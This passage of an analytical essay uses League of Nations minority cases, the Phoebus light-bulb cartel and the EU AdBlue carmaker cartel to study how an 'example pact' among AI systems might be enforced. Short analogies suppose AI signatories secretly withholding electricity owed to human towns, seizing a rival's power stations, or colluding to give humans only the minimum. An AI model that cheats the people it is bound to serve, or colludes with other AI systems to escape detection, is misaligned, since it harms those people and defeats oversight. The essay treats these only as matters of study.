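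A Polish law of 14 July 1920 put that transfer into effect. It required the courts to enter the Polish Treasury in the land registers wherever the German Empire, a German state or a German royal house had been listed as owner. It also reversed any changes those owners had made to the registers since the armistice of 11 November 1918. The Treasury could then demand the expulsion of anyone who occupied the land under an agreement with the former owner. The law named the former owners but did not mention the nationality of the occupants.

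Nearly all the occupants were German, and Prussia had settled them there for that reason. Many had signed contracts before the armistice but had not yet completed the formal transfer of title. In November 1921 the Deutschtumsbund, an association of Germans in Poland, telegraphed the League that the government had told several thousand farming families to leave before 1 December.

The settlers stood to lose their homes. Germany, their kin-state, also took up their cause, although it was not yet in the League and could not raise the matter in the Council. According to *The Permanent Court of Justice and the German Minority in Poland (1923–1934)* (Motta, 2021), Germany launched a press campaign against Warsaw's "politics of extermination". It later sent a former justice minister to speak before the Permanent Court.

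Belgium, Italy and Japan, whose representatives examined the petition for the Council, had no comparable stake. Yet they recommended that Poland suspend the evictions, and Poland agreed to several postponements. A committee of jurists then found the expulsions unjustified. When Poland disputed this, the Council asked the Court for an advisory opinion in February 1923. These guarantors did more than the enforcement condition would predict for governments with little to gain. One reason may be that putting a legal question to judges is easier for a government than accusing another state, and here no Council member had to declare that Poland had broken its promise.

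The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Certain questions relating to settlers of German origin* (1923) acknowledged that the text of the law contained no racial discrimination, and that the law also affected a few non-Germans who had bought farms from the original settlers. Neither point changed the outcome, because the treaty promised minorities the same treatment "in law and in fact". The Court held that "in fact" had a meaning of its own: "There must be equality in fact as well as ostensible legal equality".

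Poland's own argument made the law's effect easier to prove. Poland argued that the contracts were invalid because Prussia had used them to Germanise the region, which amounted to saying that the law applied to the settlers because they were German. The Court thought Poland's wish to undo the Prussian policy might be understandable, but held that the treaty existed to prevent exactly this kind of measure. According to Motta's summary of the rest of the opinion, the settlers had acquired a right to the land even without registration, and the Polish Treasury had simply replaced Prussia in the land register.

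It is less clear how much the settlers benefited. Motta reports that the League suggested full compensation for colonists who had lost undisturbed possession of their farms, and that the Council approved a Polish–German agreement in September 1924. The talk of compensation suggests that at least some did not get their land back. The authorities dissolved the Deutschtumsbund and other German organisations for subversive relations with a foreign power, and the government's supporters presented petitions to the League as proof of disloyalty. In the enforcement condition, the rival that makes an accusation bears the resulting harm, but here much of the harm fell on the people the treaty protected.

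### Albania's ban on private schools

In October 1921 Albania, which had recently joined the League, made a declaration modelled on the Polish treaty. Article 5 promised members of minorities the same treatment in law and in fact as other Albanians, and "an equal right" to maintain and establish schools at their own expense and use their own language in them. In 1933 Albania amended its constitution to reserve education to the state and close private schools "of all categories".

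Albania defended its ban on private schools by arguing that it applied to the majority too. Its lawyers claimed that Article 5 gave minorities only the same right as everyone else, so once other Albanians could not have private schools, minorities could not either. Letting minorities keep their schools, they said, would give them a privilege. But the majority could rely on state schools designed for it, while the Greek-speaking minority in the south lost the right to run its own schools.

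The League had received a warning roughly a decade earlier. In 1923 an Albanian representative told its Secretariat that his government was drafting a law against private schools, and he already defended the plan by saying it would apply to everyone. The Secretariat passed this on to Council members in May 1924, but the Council took no action. This was partly excusable, because the plan stalled and the Albanian constitution of 1928 still allowed private schools under state control.

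A number of petitions followed the ban. Himara.gr's *April 6, 1935*, an account from a local website that strongly favours the Greek minority, puts the signatures on the appeal at more than thirty thousand. The Council committee that examined the petitions had the question placed on the Council's agenda. In January 1935 the Council asked the Permanent Court whether Albania's defence agreed with "the letter and the spirit" of Article 5.

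Greece, the minority's kin-state, sent counsel to argue that it did not. Greece had wanted strong protection for Greek communities in Albania since at least 1921, when it tried to have their old Ottoman privileges written into the declaration. But a generous reading by the Court was also a risk for Greece, which had signed a minority treaty with similar wording, because minorities in Greece could rely on the same reading.

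The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected Albania's defence by eight votes to three in *Minority Schools in Albania* (1935). The majority began with the purpose of the minority treaties, which was to give minorities full equality and the means to preserve their traditions. Each aim depended on the other, because a minority that had to give up its own institutions would not really be equal.

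The majority judges reasoned from the text that Article 5 of the declaration had to add something to Article 4, which already promised all Albanians equality before the law. They read Article 5 as promising equality in fact, which can require different treatment for people whose situations differ. Replacing every private school with a state school would leave the majority population with institutions that suited it and take them away from the minority. The judges therefore treated the "equal right" as a minimum. Minorities would always be entitled to their own schools, and if other Albanians received a wider right, minorities would share it. Albania's reading would let a state abolish the minority's right by abolishing everyone else's too, which would make the promise worth very little.

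The three dissenters included the Court's president, Sir Cecil Hurst, and Count Rostworowski, who had represented Poland in the settlers' case. They began with the word "equal", arguing that a right can only be equal to some other right. If minorities kept a right whatever happened to everyone else, they reasoned, that right would be unconditional, and the declaration did not mention an unconditional right.

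The drafting history gave the dissenters some support. In 1921 Greece had proposed a clause on minority schools that left out "equal", but the League's draft, which Albania signed, contained the word. The dissenters also cited a letter from Georges Clemenceau explaining the Polish treaty. Clemenceau, who presided over the 1919 peace conference, described the corresponding article as a protection against discrimination and did not suggest that it guaranteed schools unconditionally. They also objected that a court had no objective way to weigh the minority's need for schools against the state's interest in controlling education. In their view, judges should apply a reasonably clear clause as written, even if the result seemed unsatisfactory.

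The dissenters had a good point about the word "equal". *The World Court Interprets Another International Agreement*, a legal commentary on the case, called their claim that the Court had departed from its earlier principles "impressive testimony" that deserved investigation. But their reading would have let Albania follow the wording of its promise while taking away most of its value. Three of the eleven judges still accepted that reading twelve years after the settlers' case, so a complainant could not be sure of winning a case about the spirit of a treaty.

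Still, both complaints succeeded, a higher success rate than the 0.4 that the example pact assumes for a spirit breach. But two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and committees of the Council had already examined both. Success also did not guarantee a remedy. The opinion on Albania was advisory, so it was up to the Council to see that the minority got its schools back.

### Hungary's university quota

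Hungary's university quota, known as the numerus clausus, became law in September 1920. Three months earlier, Hungary had signed the Treaty of Trianon, which promised the country's minorities equality in law and in fact. According to Spira's *Hungary's Numerus Clausus, the Jewish Minority, and the League of Nations*, the law made university admission depend on ability, patriotic loyalty and good moral conduct, and tied the number of students from each "race and nationality" to that group's share of the population. None of the main provisions Spira lists mentions Jews.

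The parliamentary debate left little doubt that the law was aimed at Jews. The deputy who opened it said it was time to determine by law how far Jewish activity should extend in all walks of life. István Haller, the education minister, pointed out that Jews, who were nearly 6% of the population, had made up 46.7% of medical students and 18.6% of law students in 1913–14. The law passed by 57 votes to 7.

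The share of Jewish students in Hungary never fell to 6%. Spira puts it at 12.5% in 1920–21, 13.9% in 1921–22 and 11.2% in 1924–25, although in Budapest it settled at about 7 or 8%. He suggests that a low Jewish birth rate probably reduced attendance more than the law did. But the birth rate does not explain why universities rejected applicants. In 1925–26 the Budapest law faculty turned away 96 Jews and 85 Christians. Other Jewish students went abroad, and by 1925 some 74 had earned medical degrees there.

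In November 1921 Britain's Joint Foreign Committee and the Alliance Israélite Universelle, a Jewish organisation based in France, petitioned the League against Hungary's quota. Their main motive was concern for fellow Jews, but in a second petition in January 1925 the British organisations also argued that the law was harming Jews elsewhere, because Jewish communities abroad had to support the excluded students and other countries might copy the quota. The 74 medical degrees had cost an international Jewish agency $26,000. That loss fell on charities that could not bring a case rather than on any state on the Council, and Hungarian Jews had no kin-state to speak for them.

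Representatives of Belgium, Spain and China brought the first petition to the Council's attention in September 1922. The Council asked Hungary for admissions figures, but Hungary took nearly two years to supply useful ones. The second petition asked the Council to send the case to the Permanent Court, as it had done for the German settlers. The Council instead sent Budapest more questions, including how officials decided who was Jewish. The government replied that they relied on documents showing a person's origin. Its representative, Count Klebelsberg, later explained that anyone who converted to avoid the law would still count as a Jew. Officials therefore had to identify Jews to apply the quota, even though its wording may have been neutral.

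### Why Hungarian Jewish leaders rejected help

In November 1925 Lucien Wolf of the Joint Foreign Committee conceded that his organisation had no official mandate from Hungarian Jewry. The requests for help had come from individuals and some unnamed organisations. Later that month, leading Jewish bodies in Hungary protested to the prime minister and the League against foreign intervention. A large meeting in Budapest resolved to fight the quota only through the Hungarian constitution, and declared that the Treaty of Trianon, "an affliction to our nation", could never be a source of justice for Hungarian Jews.

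Spira thinks these leaders would have welcomed an end to the quota but did not want outsiders to bring it about. Most Hungarian Jews regarded themselves as Hungarians of the Jewish faith. Claiming protection as a minority would have meant accepting the separate status their opponents wanted to impose on them. It would also have meant relying on a treaty that most Hungarians hated because it had taken so much of the country's territory.

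Jewish leaders also had reason to be afraid. A Budapest court sentenced Eugene Halass to a year in prison for insulting the nation after he sent circulars asking Jewish communities abroad for help. In December 1925 the leader of an anti-Semitic association threatened to close the universities by force if the government abolished the quota. It is therefore difficult to tell how far the protests expressed what Jewish leaders wanted rather than what was safe to say.

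Klebelsberg told the Council that the protests left no real case against Hungary. He called the law a temporary response to the upheaval caused by Trianon, with too many graduates competing for too few posts. He also argued that it treated everybody equally, because it limited every group, including the Magyar majority, in proportion. Albania later used a similar defence for its schools. But a quota proportional to population can still deny a well-qualified applicant a place because of his group.

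On 12 December 1925 the Council accepted Hungary's assurance that the law was exceptional and temporary, and decided to wait for it to be amended soon. Afrânio de Mello Franco of Brazil presented the case. Three days earlier he had told the Council that, in his personal view, minority protection was meant to prepare the way for complete national unity, not to create groups that saw themselves as permanently foreign. The United Nations study quotes this remark when discussing how long the system should last. Someone with that view would probably have found the Hungarian Jewish protests persuasive.

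Spira criticises the Council for asking how Hungary applied the law instead of whether the law was compatible with the treaty. The criticism goes a little too far, because the Court's 1923 opinion had made a law's practical effect part of the test. The Council was right to want figures, but it had a useful set by September 1924 and still did not ask the Court what they meant.

A similar disavowal could happen under the example pact. The people in B's territory depend on B for electricity, so if A accused B on their behalf, B could press them to say they wanted no help. A could then cite their statement to justify dropping a complaint it had little interest in pursuing. The Council had less reason than A would to accept a disavowal without question, because the peace treaty had made the Council responsible for the guarantee.

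### One man's petition from Upper Silesia

The convention on Upper Silesia that Germany and Poland signed in May 1922 set up a minorities office in each part of the region and an international commission for the whole. It also let members of minorities petition the League Council directly. According to the United Nations study, no other minority had this right.

Franz Bernheim used that right in 1933 against the anti-Jewish laws of the new Nazi government. As a Jew in German Upper Silesia, he belonged to the minority that the laws targeted, and he did not need a foreign government to decide that his case was worth pursuing. He also did not have to prove a hidden purpose, because the laws were openly discriminatory and the convention guaranteed equality. In terms of the example pact, his complaint was about a letter breach. Germany suspended the laws in its part of Upper Silesia after his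 petition.

Germany may have had a further reason to give way. The same convention protected Germans in Polish Upper Silesia, and Germany had relied on it less than three years before when it complained to the Council about Polish violence. If Germany had openly repudiated its own duties, it would have found it harder to hold Poland to the same rules. B has no such reason to honor the human clause in the example pact, because it loses no protection of its own by cheating the towns.

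Bernheim's success did not help Jews elsewhere in Germany, because the country's minority obligations applied only in Upper Silesia. Those obligations ended in 1937, fifteen years after the convention was signed, although the United Nations study gives the year as 1935. Standing therefore helped only people whom an obligation already covered, and only while that obligation was in force.

### Kin-states as enforcers

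Twice in these disputes the Council put a neutrally worded law before the Court, and both times the judges looked past the wording to the law's effect. Getting a question to the Court at all was harder. Every minority whose case reached it, including the German settlers and the Greek speakers of Albania, had a kin-state. Hungary's Jewish students had none, and their case never reached the Court. The disavowal by Hungarian Jewish leaders may explain part of the difference, but the Council had already let three years pass before they spoke.

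Members of Council committees, rather than Germany or Greece, formally brought the two cases after the minorities themselves petitioned. A kin-state seems to have helped mainly by supplying publicity and lawyers, and perhaps by making it harder for the Council to drop the matter.

But a kin-state helps its own people, and sometimes only when it suits the state, as with Poland's choice of petitions. Germany was no more consistent, since it complained about the treatment of Germans in Poland while the Nazi government persecuted Jews at home. According to Motta, after Germany joined the League in 1926, German organisations concerned with Germans abroad financed much propaganda and many petitions against Poland. He quotes the historian Carole Fink, who saw in Germany's policy a mixture of "revisionist hopes, völkisch arrogance, and humanitarian concern". Völkisch refers to an ethnic and often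 racial form of German nationalism. The humanitarian concern may have been sincere, but Poland could not easily separate it from Germany's wish to recover territory.

This suspicion hurt the minority even when its complaints were sound. Poland could portray petitioners as agents of a hostile power, as it did with the Deutschtumsbund. Germany later used the grievances of Germans in Czechoslovakia and Poland to justify taking territory from both countries in 1938 and 1939. The League's guarantee was supposed to rule out direct action by individual states, but by then it had little authority left.

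The settlers' case suggests that an accuser with its own ambitions, such as a kin-state, does less damage when it can supply evidence and argument but cannot decide the outcome or choose the penalty. The settlers and Germany had strong motives to complain, but governments with less at stake decided whether to refer the matter, and judges ruled on it. The Permanent Court of International Justice said that it did not matter who had induced Council members to raise the case.

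The example pact has no separate judge. If A had close ties to some of the humans in B's territory, perhaps because it had once worked for them, it might accuse B on their behalf and ignore everyone else there. It could also use B's breach as an excuse to seize B's power stations, which would punish B but might not return any electricity to the towns.

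## The Phoebus light-bulb cartel

Most members of the League Council lost nothing when a state mistreated a minority, and they seldom accused it. A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition, usually to keep prices high. Unlike most Council members, each firm loses sales when another breaks the agreement. In 1924 the world's main light-bulb makers formed a cartel called Phoebus, whose members watched one another very closely.

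### What the lamp makers agreed

European lamp makers first tried to keep prices up with a shared price list. *United States v. General Electric Co* (Forman, 1949), an American judgment on monopoly in the lamp industry, quotes letters from J. M. Woodward, who represented General Electric's foreign arm in Europe. He wrote in April 1924 that the price cartel had broken down "utterly" in February. The collapse had persuaded Meinhardt, of the German maker Osram, that a price list was useless by itself.

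On 20 December 1924 the makers signed a much fuller agreement in Zurich. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) gives its formal name as the Convention for the Development and Progress of the International Incandescent Electric Lamp. The name Phoebus came from the Swiss company that the members set up to run the agreement. The members included Osram, Philips of the Netherlands, Compagnie des Lampes of France, Tokyo Electric and a group of British firms.

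General Electric's part is less clear. EC&M, an electrical trade magazine, lists it among the founders. According to Forman, Woodward signed subject to the approval of General Electric's foreign arm, which never ratified his signature, but several of that company's subsidiaries did sign. Woodward became general counsel to Phoebus.

The agreement covered the world outside the United States and Canada. Only one local manufacturer could sell in each "home country", while all the members could sell in "common territory". Each member had a sales quota for each country. The members also exchanged technical information and promised not to help any lamp maker outside the agreement.

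By 1925, according to EC&M, the cartel had also limited the life of household bulbs to 1,000 hours. This account comes from a 2014 article by Markus Krajewski, who used Osram's company records in the Berlin Municipal Archives, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Story Behind the Story Behind the Great Lightbulb Conspiracy*.

### How the members caught and punished cheats

Each factory regularly sent sample bulbs to the cartel's central laboratory in Switzerland, according to HughPickens.com's summary of Krajewski's article, *The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy*. The cartel fined makers whose bulbs lasted more than 1,000 hours. A 1929 table set the fines in Swiss francs, based on the number of extra hours.

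Members that sold more than their quota also paid penalties, and a Phoebus tribunal could settle disputes between them. General Electric's American licences, which were separate from Phoebus, show how such a penalty could work. According to the government's complaint in the American case, Westinghouse, the company's largest domestic rival, paid General Electric a royalty of 1% on sales within its quota and 30% on sales above the quota. Smaller licensees had to open their books, warehouses and factories to General Electric's inspectors.

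Laboratory tests did not rule out every way of cheating. A filament running below its intended voltage burns cooler and lasts longer, so a maker could supply a bulb that lasted 1,000 hours at its marked voltage but sell it in a town where the mains voltage was lower. If the rules covered only the marked voltage, this would breach the spirit of the agreement but not its letter. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, easily recognised the threat because he was watching for anything that would bring long-lived bulbs back. He warned another cartel executive that members might "sink back into the same mire" if they paid no attention to voltages.

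### Why a longer-lasting bulb hurt the other members

At the same price, many buyers would choose a longer-lasting bulb, so a maker that offered one could take customers from its partners. The quotas limited that gain, but longer-lasting bulbs would hurt the partners even if the maker stayed within its quota.

Suppose households need 10 billion hours of light a year from bulbs of the same wattage, and every bulb lasts 1,000 hours. The cartel sells 10 million bulbs a year, 2 million from one member and 8 million from its partners. If that member's bulbs last 1,500 hours instead, its 2 million bulbs supply 3 billion hours rather than 2 billion. Once households have adjusted, they need only 7 million bulbs a year from the partners, who lose an eighth of their sales. The member has kept to its quota and could probably charge more for its better bulb.

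That lost eighth is a spillover loss. In the enforcement condition, r was large for each partner, and so was d, because a maker that got away with selling longer-lasting bulbs would presumably keep doing so. Regular testing raised q, the chance that an accusation would succeed. The members therefore had good reason to pay for a laboratory.

Buyers had no part in the agreement or its enforcement. *Monograph of the electrical industry*, written while the agreement was in force, lists a standard quality and wider use of electric light "to the benefit of the consumer" among the agreement's aims. But the tribunal was for disputes between members, so a buyer who wanted a bulb that lasted 2,000 hours had no standing to complain that the cartel had made such bulbs hard to get.

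### The case for a shorter life

The makers had a serious technical defence. A hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity, but it also evaporates faster and breaks sooner. A witness named Harrison explained this in General Electric's defence, and the company produced a calculation comparing 100-watt lamps. It found that, for the same amount of light, a customer would spend less in total, including electricity, on two lamps designed to last 750 hours each than on one designed to last 1,500. The trade-off is real, although General Electric had an obvious interest in this result.

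Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission largely accepted this defence in 1951. In a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*, the commission wrote that ordinary lamps had been designed for an average minimum life of 1,000 hours both before Phoebus and since. It thought no single lifetime could suit every customer, so any standard had to be a compromise. The manufacturers told the commission that 1,000 hours was the best compromise, and nobody gave it evidence to the contrary. It concluded that the allegation that Phoebus had shortened lamp life to sell more lamps was misconceived.

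This is hard to reconcile with other accounts of how long earlier bulbs lasted. EC&M gives 1,500 to 2,000 hours, and HughPickens.com's summary gives 1,500 to 2,500. These are ranges for common bulbs rather than measured averages, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The accounts may also describe different things. If 1,000 hours was a minimum before 1924, many bulbs could have lasted much longer, and the cartel's fines would have turned that minimum into something closer to a maximum.

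The commission also noted that nobody had made the allegation in evidence before it, so it had little reason to look for internal letters and reports like those Krajewski later found in Osram's files. According to IEEE Spectrum, these documents showed how the cartel conspired to engineer a shorter-lived bulb.

The commission did not clear the industry of restricting competition. According to Hansard (1951), the responsible minister told Parliament that members of the Electric Lamp Manufacturers' Association supplied about 60% of Britain's lamps and had several arrangements that restricted competition. One was a veto on lamps that lasted longer than a set time, according to The Spectator's *E Luce Luceillum* (1951). The magazine added that lamps were considerably cheaper than in 1939, excluding purchase tax, but thought sharing out markets was clearly against the public interest.

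General Electric's behaviour in the United States, outside Phoebus territory, shows how the two motives could mix. In 1932 its engineers studied a proposal to halve the life of torch bulbs, so that a bulb would last for one battery instead of two. They expected the shorter-lived bulbs to be brighter. An internal letter estimated that the change would increase the company's torch-bulb business by about 60%, and its author saw no logical reason to wait. Harrison testified that General Electric sold the new bulbs more cheaply alongside the older kind, so customers could choose. He said the company later went back to a bulb life of about two batteries because some bulbs had burned out before the battery did, which annoyed customers. The government argued that the real reason was a battery maker's refusal to approve the change.

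Forman accepted that a lamp's life and its brightness were closely connected, but he thought the episode showed that General Electric was able to shorten a lamp's life. The brightness argument can justify selling a 1,000-hour bulb, but not fining a maker for selling a longer-lasting one to somebody who wants it, such as a landlord who has to send a man up a ladder to change a stairwell bulb.

### What holds a cartel together

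In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler treated collusion mainly as a problem of policing. Once firms have agreed on a high price, each can gain by secretly selling for a little less, so the agreement will last only if the others are likely to find out. A firm can sometimes infer a rival's secret price cut when it loses more customers than chance would explain. Stigler thought that fixing market shares was probably the most efficient protection against secret cuts, since a firm that cannot keep the extra customers has little reason to undercut. The lamp makers had adopted a similar solution forty years earlier, after their price list failed.

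Even if its partners are sure to find out, a firm will cheat if the punishment is too mild or comes too late. Suppose a firm earns 10 million francs a year by keeping to the cartel's price. If it undercuts its partners, it earns 18 million a year until they find out. They then start a price war, during which the firm earns 4 million a year, and afterwards everybody returns to the cartel's price. The firm values money received a year from now at 90% of its value today.

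| Partners find out after | Length of price war | Extra profit from undercutting (million francs) | Loss from price war (million francs) | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | One year | 8.0 | 5.4 | Yes |
| One year | Two years | 8.0 | 10.3 | No |
| Two years | Two years | 15.2 | 9.2 | Yes |

A two-year price war deters the firm if its partners find out within a year, but not if it can hide the price cut for two years. The firm may also doubt that its partners would start a price war, because their own profits would fall too. A fine costs the partners less because they don't have to cut their own prices. If they found out after one year, a fine of about 9 million francs would make undercutting unprofitable. A Phoebus member could have refused to pay a fine, but if it had left the agreement, it would probably have lost the other members' technical help.

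The threat of future losses also works better in a long agreement. Woodward insisted that the new pact last at least twelve years, preferably fifteen, whereas Philips had wanted only three to five. In a three-year agreement, a firm that undercut its partners in the second year would face at most one year of punishment, which in the example is too little to deter it.

Woodward also wanted his European partners to believe that General Electric could hurt them. In January 1924 he argued that central European factories in which his company had an interest should be free to sell in Germany, Scandinavia and the Baltic states. He wrote that the connection with these factories gave General Electric "a maximum of menace for a minimum of investment" and ensured the respect of Philips and Meinhardt. Three years later he thought that competition from Westinghouse, which was outside the agreement, might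 frighten the Europeans into behaving well for perhaps ten years.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot observe each other's sales. Each firm sees only the market price, which can fall because a firm has secretly sold too much or because demand is weak. The firms agree to compete hard for a fixed period whenever the price drops below a certain level. This threat deters them all from cheating, but price wars still break out when demand is weak enough. The firms have to fight these wars even though nobody has cheated, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished.

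Phoebus reduced this uncertainty by testing bulbs directly, so a maker whose sales fell did not have to guess whether a partner's bulbs were lasting too long.

In both theories, cheating must hurt the other members. The harm gives them both a reason to punish the cheating and evidence of it, since they see their own prices or sales fall. In the example pact, A would notice at once if B seized A's computers. But if B withheld electricity from the towns, nothing at A's own computing centres would change, so A would have to go looking for the breach.

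### Leniency programmes

The people a cartel harms often don't know about it, and its members seldom reveal what they know. Governments have tried to encourage members to confess through leniency programmes, which waive some or all of the punishment for the first firm to confess if it gives evidence against its partners. The United States introduced such a programme in 1978. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first qualifying firm to come forward before an investigation began. The European Union adopted its own programme in 1996.

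Leniency makes silence riskier. A guilty firm could otherwise expect its partners to keep quiet because they are guilty too, but under leniency it knows that any of them could escape punishment by confessing first, and that the rest would then be punished. In the enforcement condition, leniency reduces f, the forbearance that an accuser loses, because partners can no longer threaten the accuser with punishment for offences it has already confessed. Leniency also gives the accuser a private gain, which is part of b, if it expected to be caught anyway.

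The leniency programme's effect is difficult to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. If more cases come to light, the programme may be catching more cartels, or there may be more of them. Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), used two decades of American cases to separate these possibilities. Discoveries rose around the time of the 1993 reform and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the programme first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. He estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by roughly 60% and cut the formation rate by a similar proportion. The second estimate depends more on his model, because it concerns cartels that nobody saw.

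Laboratory results are more mixed. Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, had people play firms that could agree on prices. Leniency for firms that reported a cartel discouraged cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices did not fall until the experimenters also rewarded firms for reporting.

A pact between AI systems could copy this idea by waiving punishment for the first signatory to confess its own breaches of the human clause and report a partner's. But signatories would have little to fear unless some body could impose a serious penalty, as governments do on cartels. A signatory that had kept the clause would have no punishment to escape, so it would need a reward for reporting a breach, as in the last part of the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues. A signatory that had cheated would still have to give up the electricity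 it was withholding, which might be worth more to it than immunity.

### How far the comparison holds

The Phoebus lamp makers worked together to limit what buyers could get, whereas the signatories of the example pact promise to protect humans. The cartel's rule on bulb life was a reciprocal clause, so the fact that members enforced it strictly does not show that they would have enforced a promise to buyers. A closer parallel is firms that jointly weaken a duty they already owe to the public, as carmakers did over emissions and recycling.

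Phoebus shows that fierce rivals can inspect each other's products, agree on penalties and collect them when a breach costs them sales. If A, B and C built similar checks for their computing centres but left the towns' electricity meters unread, the most likely explanation would be that they did not care to know what the meters showed. The comparison works less well for breaches of the treaty's spirit. A laboratory can measure a bulb's life by leaving it on until it fails, but no equally simple test could show whether the people in B's towns were living well.

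## Carmakers who jointly weakened duties owed to the public

Carmakers in the European Union (EU) owe the public a duty, because the law limits how much their cars may pollute the air. Lamp buyers before Phoebus had no such protection, since nobody had promised them that bulbs would last a certain time. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that three rival German carmakers had agreed not to compete at cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Like the towns in the example pact, the people breathing the exhaust had no part in the talks.

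### How AdBlue cleans diesel exhaust

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides (NOx), poisonous gases that also help form smog and fine particles. Many larger diesel cars spray AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust, where a catalyst helps turn the NOx into nitrogen and water. Engineers call this selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

AdBlue has its own tank, which takes up boot space. Carmakers did not want owners to have to refill it between annual services, because the chore might put people off diesel cars. If a tank has to last a fixed distance, making it smaller leaves less AdBlue for each kilometre, so the car emits more NOx.

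A 10-litre AdBlue tank that must last 10,000 kilometres can supply 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an engineering study in which a car needed 2 to 2.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres to meet the EU's 2014 emissions limit in real driving. At that rate the tank would be empty after 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres. The carmaker could fit a larger tank, ask the owner to refill it more often, or inject less AdBlue and let the car pollute more.

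### What the carmakers agreed

Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had met regularly since the 1990s. On 25 June 2009 the firms agreed to use small AdBlue tanks with a range of 10,000 kilometres, which they took to mean 8 to 10 litres for most carmakers. According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of its summary of the decision, the firms knew that more AdBlue could clean exhaust better than the law required in some driving conditions. They also expected stricter rules to require more AdBlue, and signalled to one another that none of them would try to exceed the requirements.

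The cartel lasted a little over five years. It ended on 1 October 2014, when the firms confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank size. The tanks they fitted had remained much larger than the sizes they discussed. BMW Group stresses this in its defence, and says it put two tanks in most vehicles and added a second device to trap NOx. But under EU competition law, the Commission only had to prove that the agreement aimed to restrict competition, not that it had made any car dirtier.

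The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of about €875 million (Euronews, 2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had been the first to report the cartel. It avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. All three firms admitted their involvement and settled. The Commission took 20% off every fine because it had never punished a cartel solely for restricting matters such as technical development.

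The firms had cooperated on much else that the Commission's competition department saw no reason to pursue. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the department's head, lists a standard filler neck, which lets drivers use any bottle or pump, and shared minimum quality requirements for SCR parts, which each firm was free to exceed. The agreement on tanks was different because the firms also promised not to do better than the legal minimum. In the example pact, A, B and C would do the same if they privately agreed that none would give its towns more than the 100 units of electricity in the human clause.

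### The software that cheated emissions tests

The AdBlue agreement was separate from the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software let some Volkswagen diesels recognise a laboratory test and clean their exhaust more thoroughly there than on the road. No rival carmaker exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University measured high emissions from Volkswagen cars on the road, and American regulators pursued the matter until the company admitted to the software in September 2015.

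It is unclear whether BMW or Daimler knew about Volkswagen's software. Alé-Chilet and colleagues found no evidence that the firms explicitly coordinated on such software or on breaking the emission limits. The firms developed a shared software platform for dosing AdBlue, but according to the European Commission letter, each carmaker entered its own data for each model, so BMW and Daimler could have worked on the platform without knowing how Volkswagen set up its cars. They may also have known and said nothing. Without evidence either way, this case can't be used as an example of rivals overlooking a breach.

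The evidence is better on what the firms knew about their tanks. According to a 2011 internal report cited by Alé-Chilet and colleagues, the coming limit would require large tanks because cars would use 50% more AdBlue. In May 2014, Audi warned by email that costly larger tanks might be necessary. Alé-Chilet and colleagues conclude that by agreeing on tank sizes and refills, the firms implicitly agreed to miss the limit.

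The Commission found only that the firms had agreed not to do better than the legal standard, and left it to national authorities to decide whether the cars met it. Its position differs from that of Alé-Chilet and colleagues partly because they judge a car by its emissions on the road, which the limit was supposed to reduce. A car could pass the laboratory test, and perhaps be legal, while polluting far more in traffic. In the terms of the example pact, Alé-Chilet and colleagues are describing a spirit breach.

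### Why breaking a rule together can pay

A carmaker that fits small tanks saves money and can offer more boot space, so it takes customers from rivals that fit large ones. It would therefore sell more cars by cheating alone than by cheating alongside its rivals. Alé-Chilet and colleagues built a model to explain why the German firms would cooperate anyway.

In the model, each firm's payoff is its profit from sales minus the penalty it expects for missing the emission limit. The expected penalty is the chance that a regulator inspects the firm, multiplied by the fines, legal costs and lost reputation that would follow. The invented figures below, in millions of euros, show how a firm might be unwilling to cheat alone but willing to cheat with its rivals.

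| What the firms do | Profit from sales | Expected penalty | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| This firm cheats alone | 120 | 25 | 95 |
| All cheat | 110 | 5 | 105 |

The firm's profit from sales is 10 lower when everybody cheats than when it cheats alone, because it no longer takes customers from honest rivals. It still prefers to cheat with the others because its expected penalty is 20 lower. More generally, a firm that refuses to cheat alone but agrees to cheat with others must satisfy

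E₁ − E₂ ≥ P₁ − P₂ + G

E₁ and P₁ are the firm's expected penalty and its profit from sales if it cheats alone, and E₂ and P₂ are the same quantities if all the firms cheat. G is the fine it expects from competition authorities for making the agreement. In the table G is zero, but if it were more than 5, the firm would do better to comply. The German carmakers kept written records of their talks, and Alé-Chilet and colleagues think this suggests the carmakers may not have expected any such fine.

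The expected penalty might fall partly because a scandal hurts a firm less when its rivals are also involved, since buyers cannot simply switch to them. Governments may also hesitate to punish a whole industry. EU countries enforce the emission limits themselves, and carmakers employ 11% of Germany's manufacturing workers.

Joint cheating also makes rivals less likely to report one another, because each would risk exposing itself. That risk raises the lost forbearance, f, in the enforcement condition.

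Finally, regulators may compare firms. If one carmaker fits a 10-litre tank and all the others fit 25 litres, an inspector will probably ask why. If they all fit 10 litres, nothing looks unusual. But if one of them then switches to 25 litres, it draws attention to the others without accusing anybody. A firm that exceeds the minimum can therefore threaten its rivals, so besides tolerating bad conduct, they may want to punish that firm for its good conduct.

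The German firms could have done this by shutting a partner out of their joint research, but Alé-Chilet and colleagues had no data on whether they ever did. The firms failed to agree on a uniform tank size, which suggests that any pressure they put on one another had limits.

### What the agreement may have cost the public

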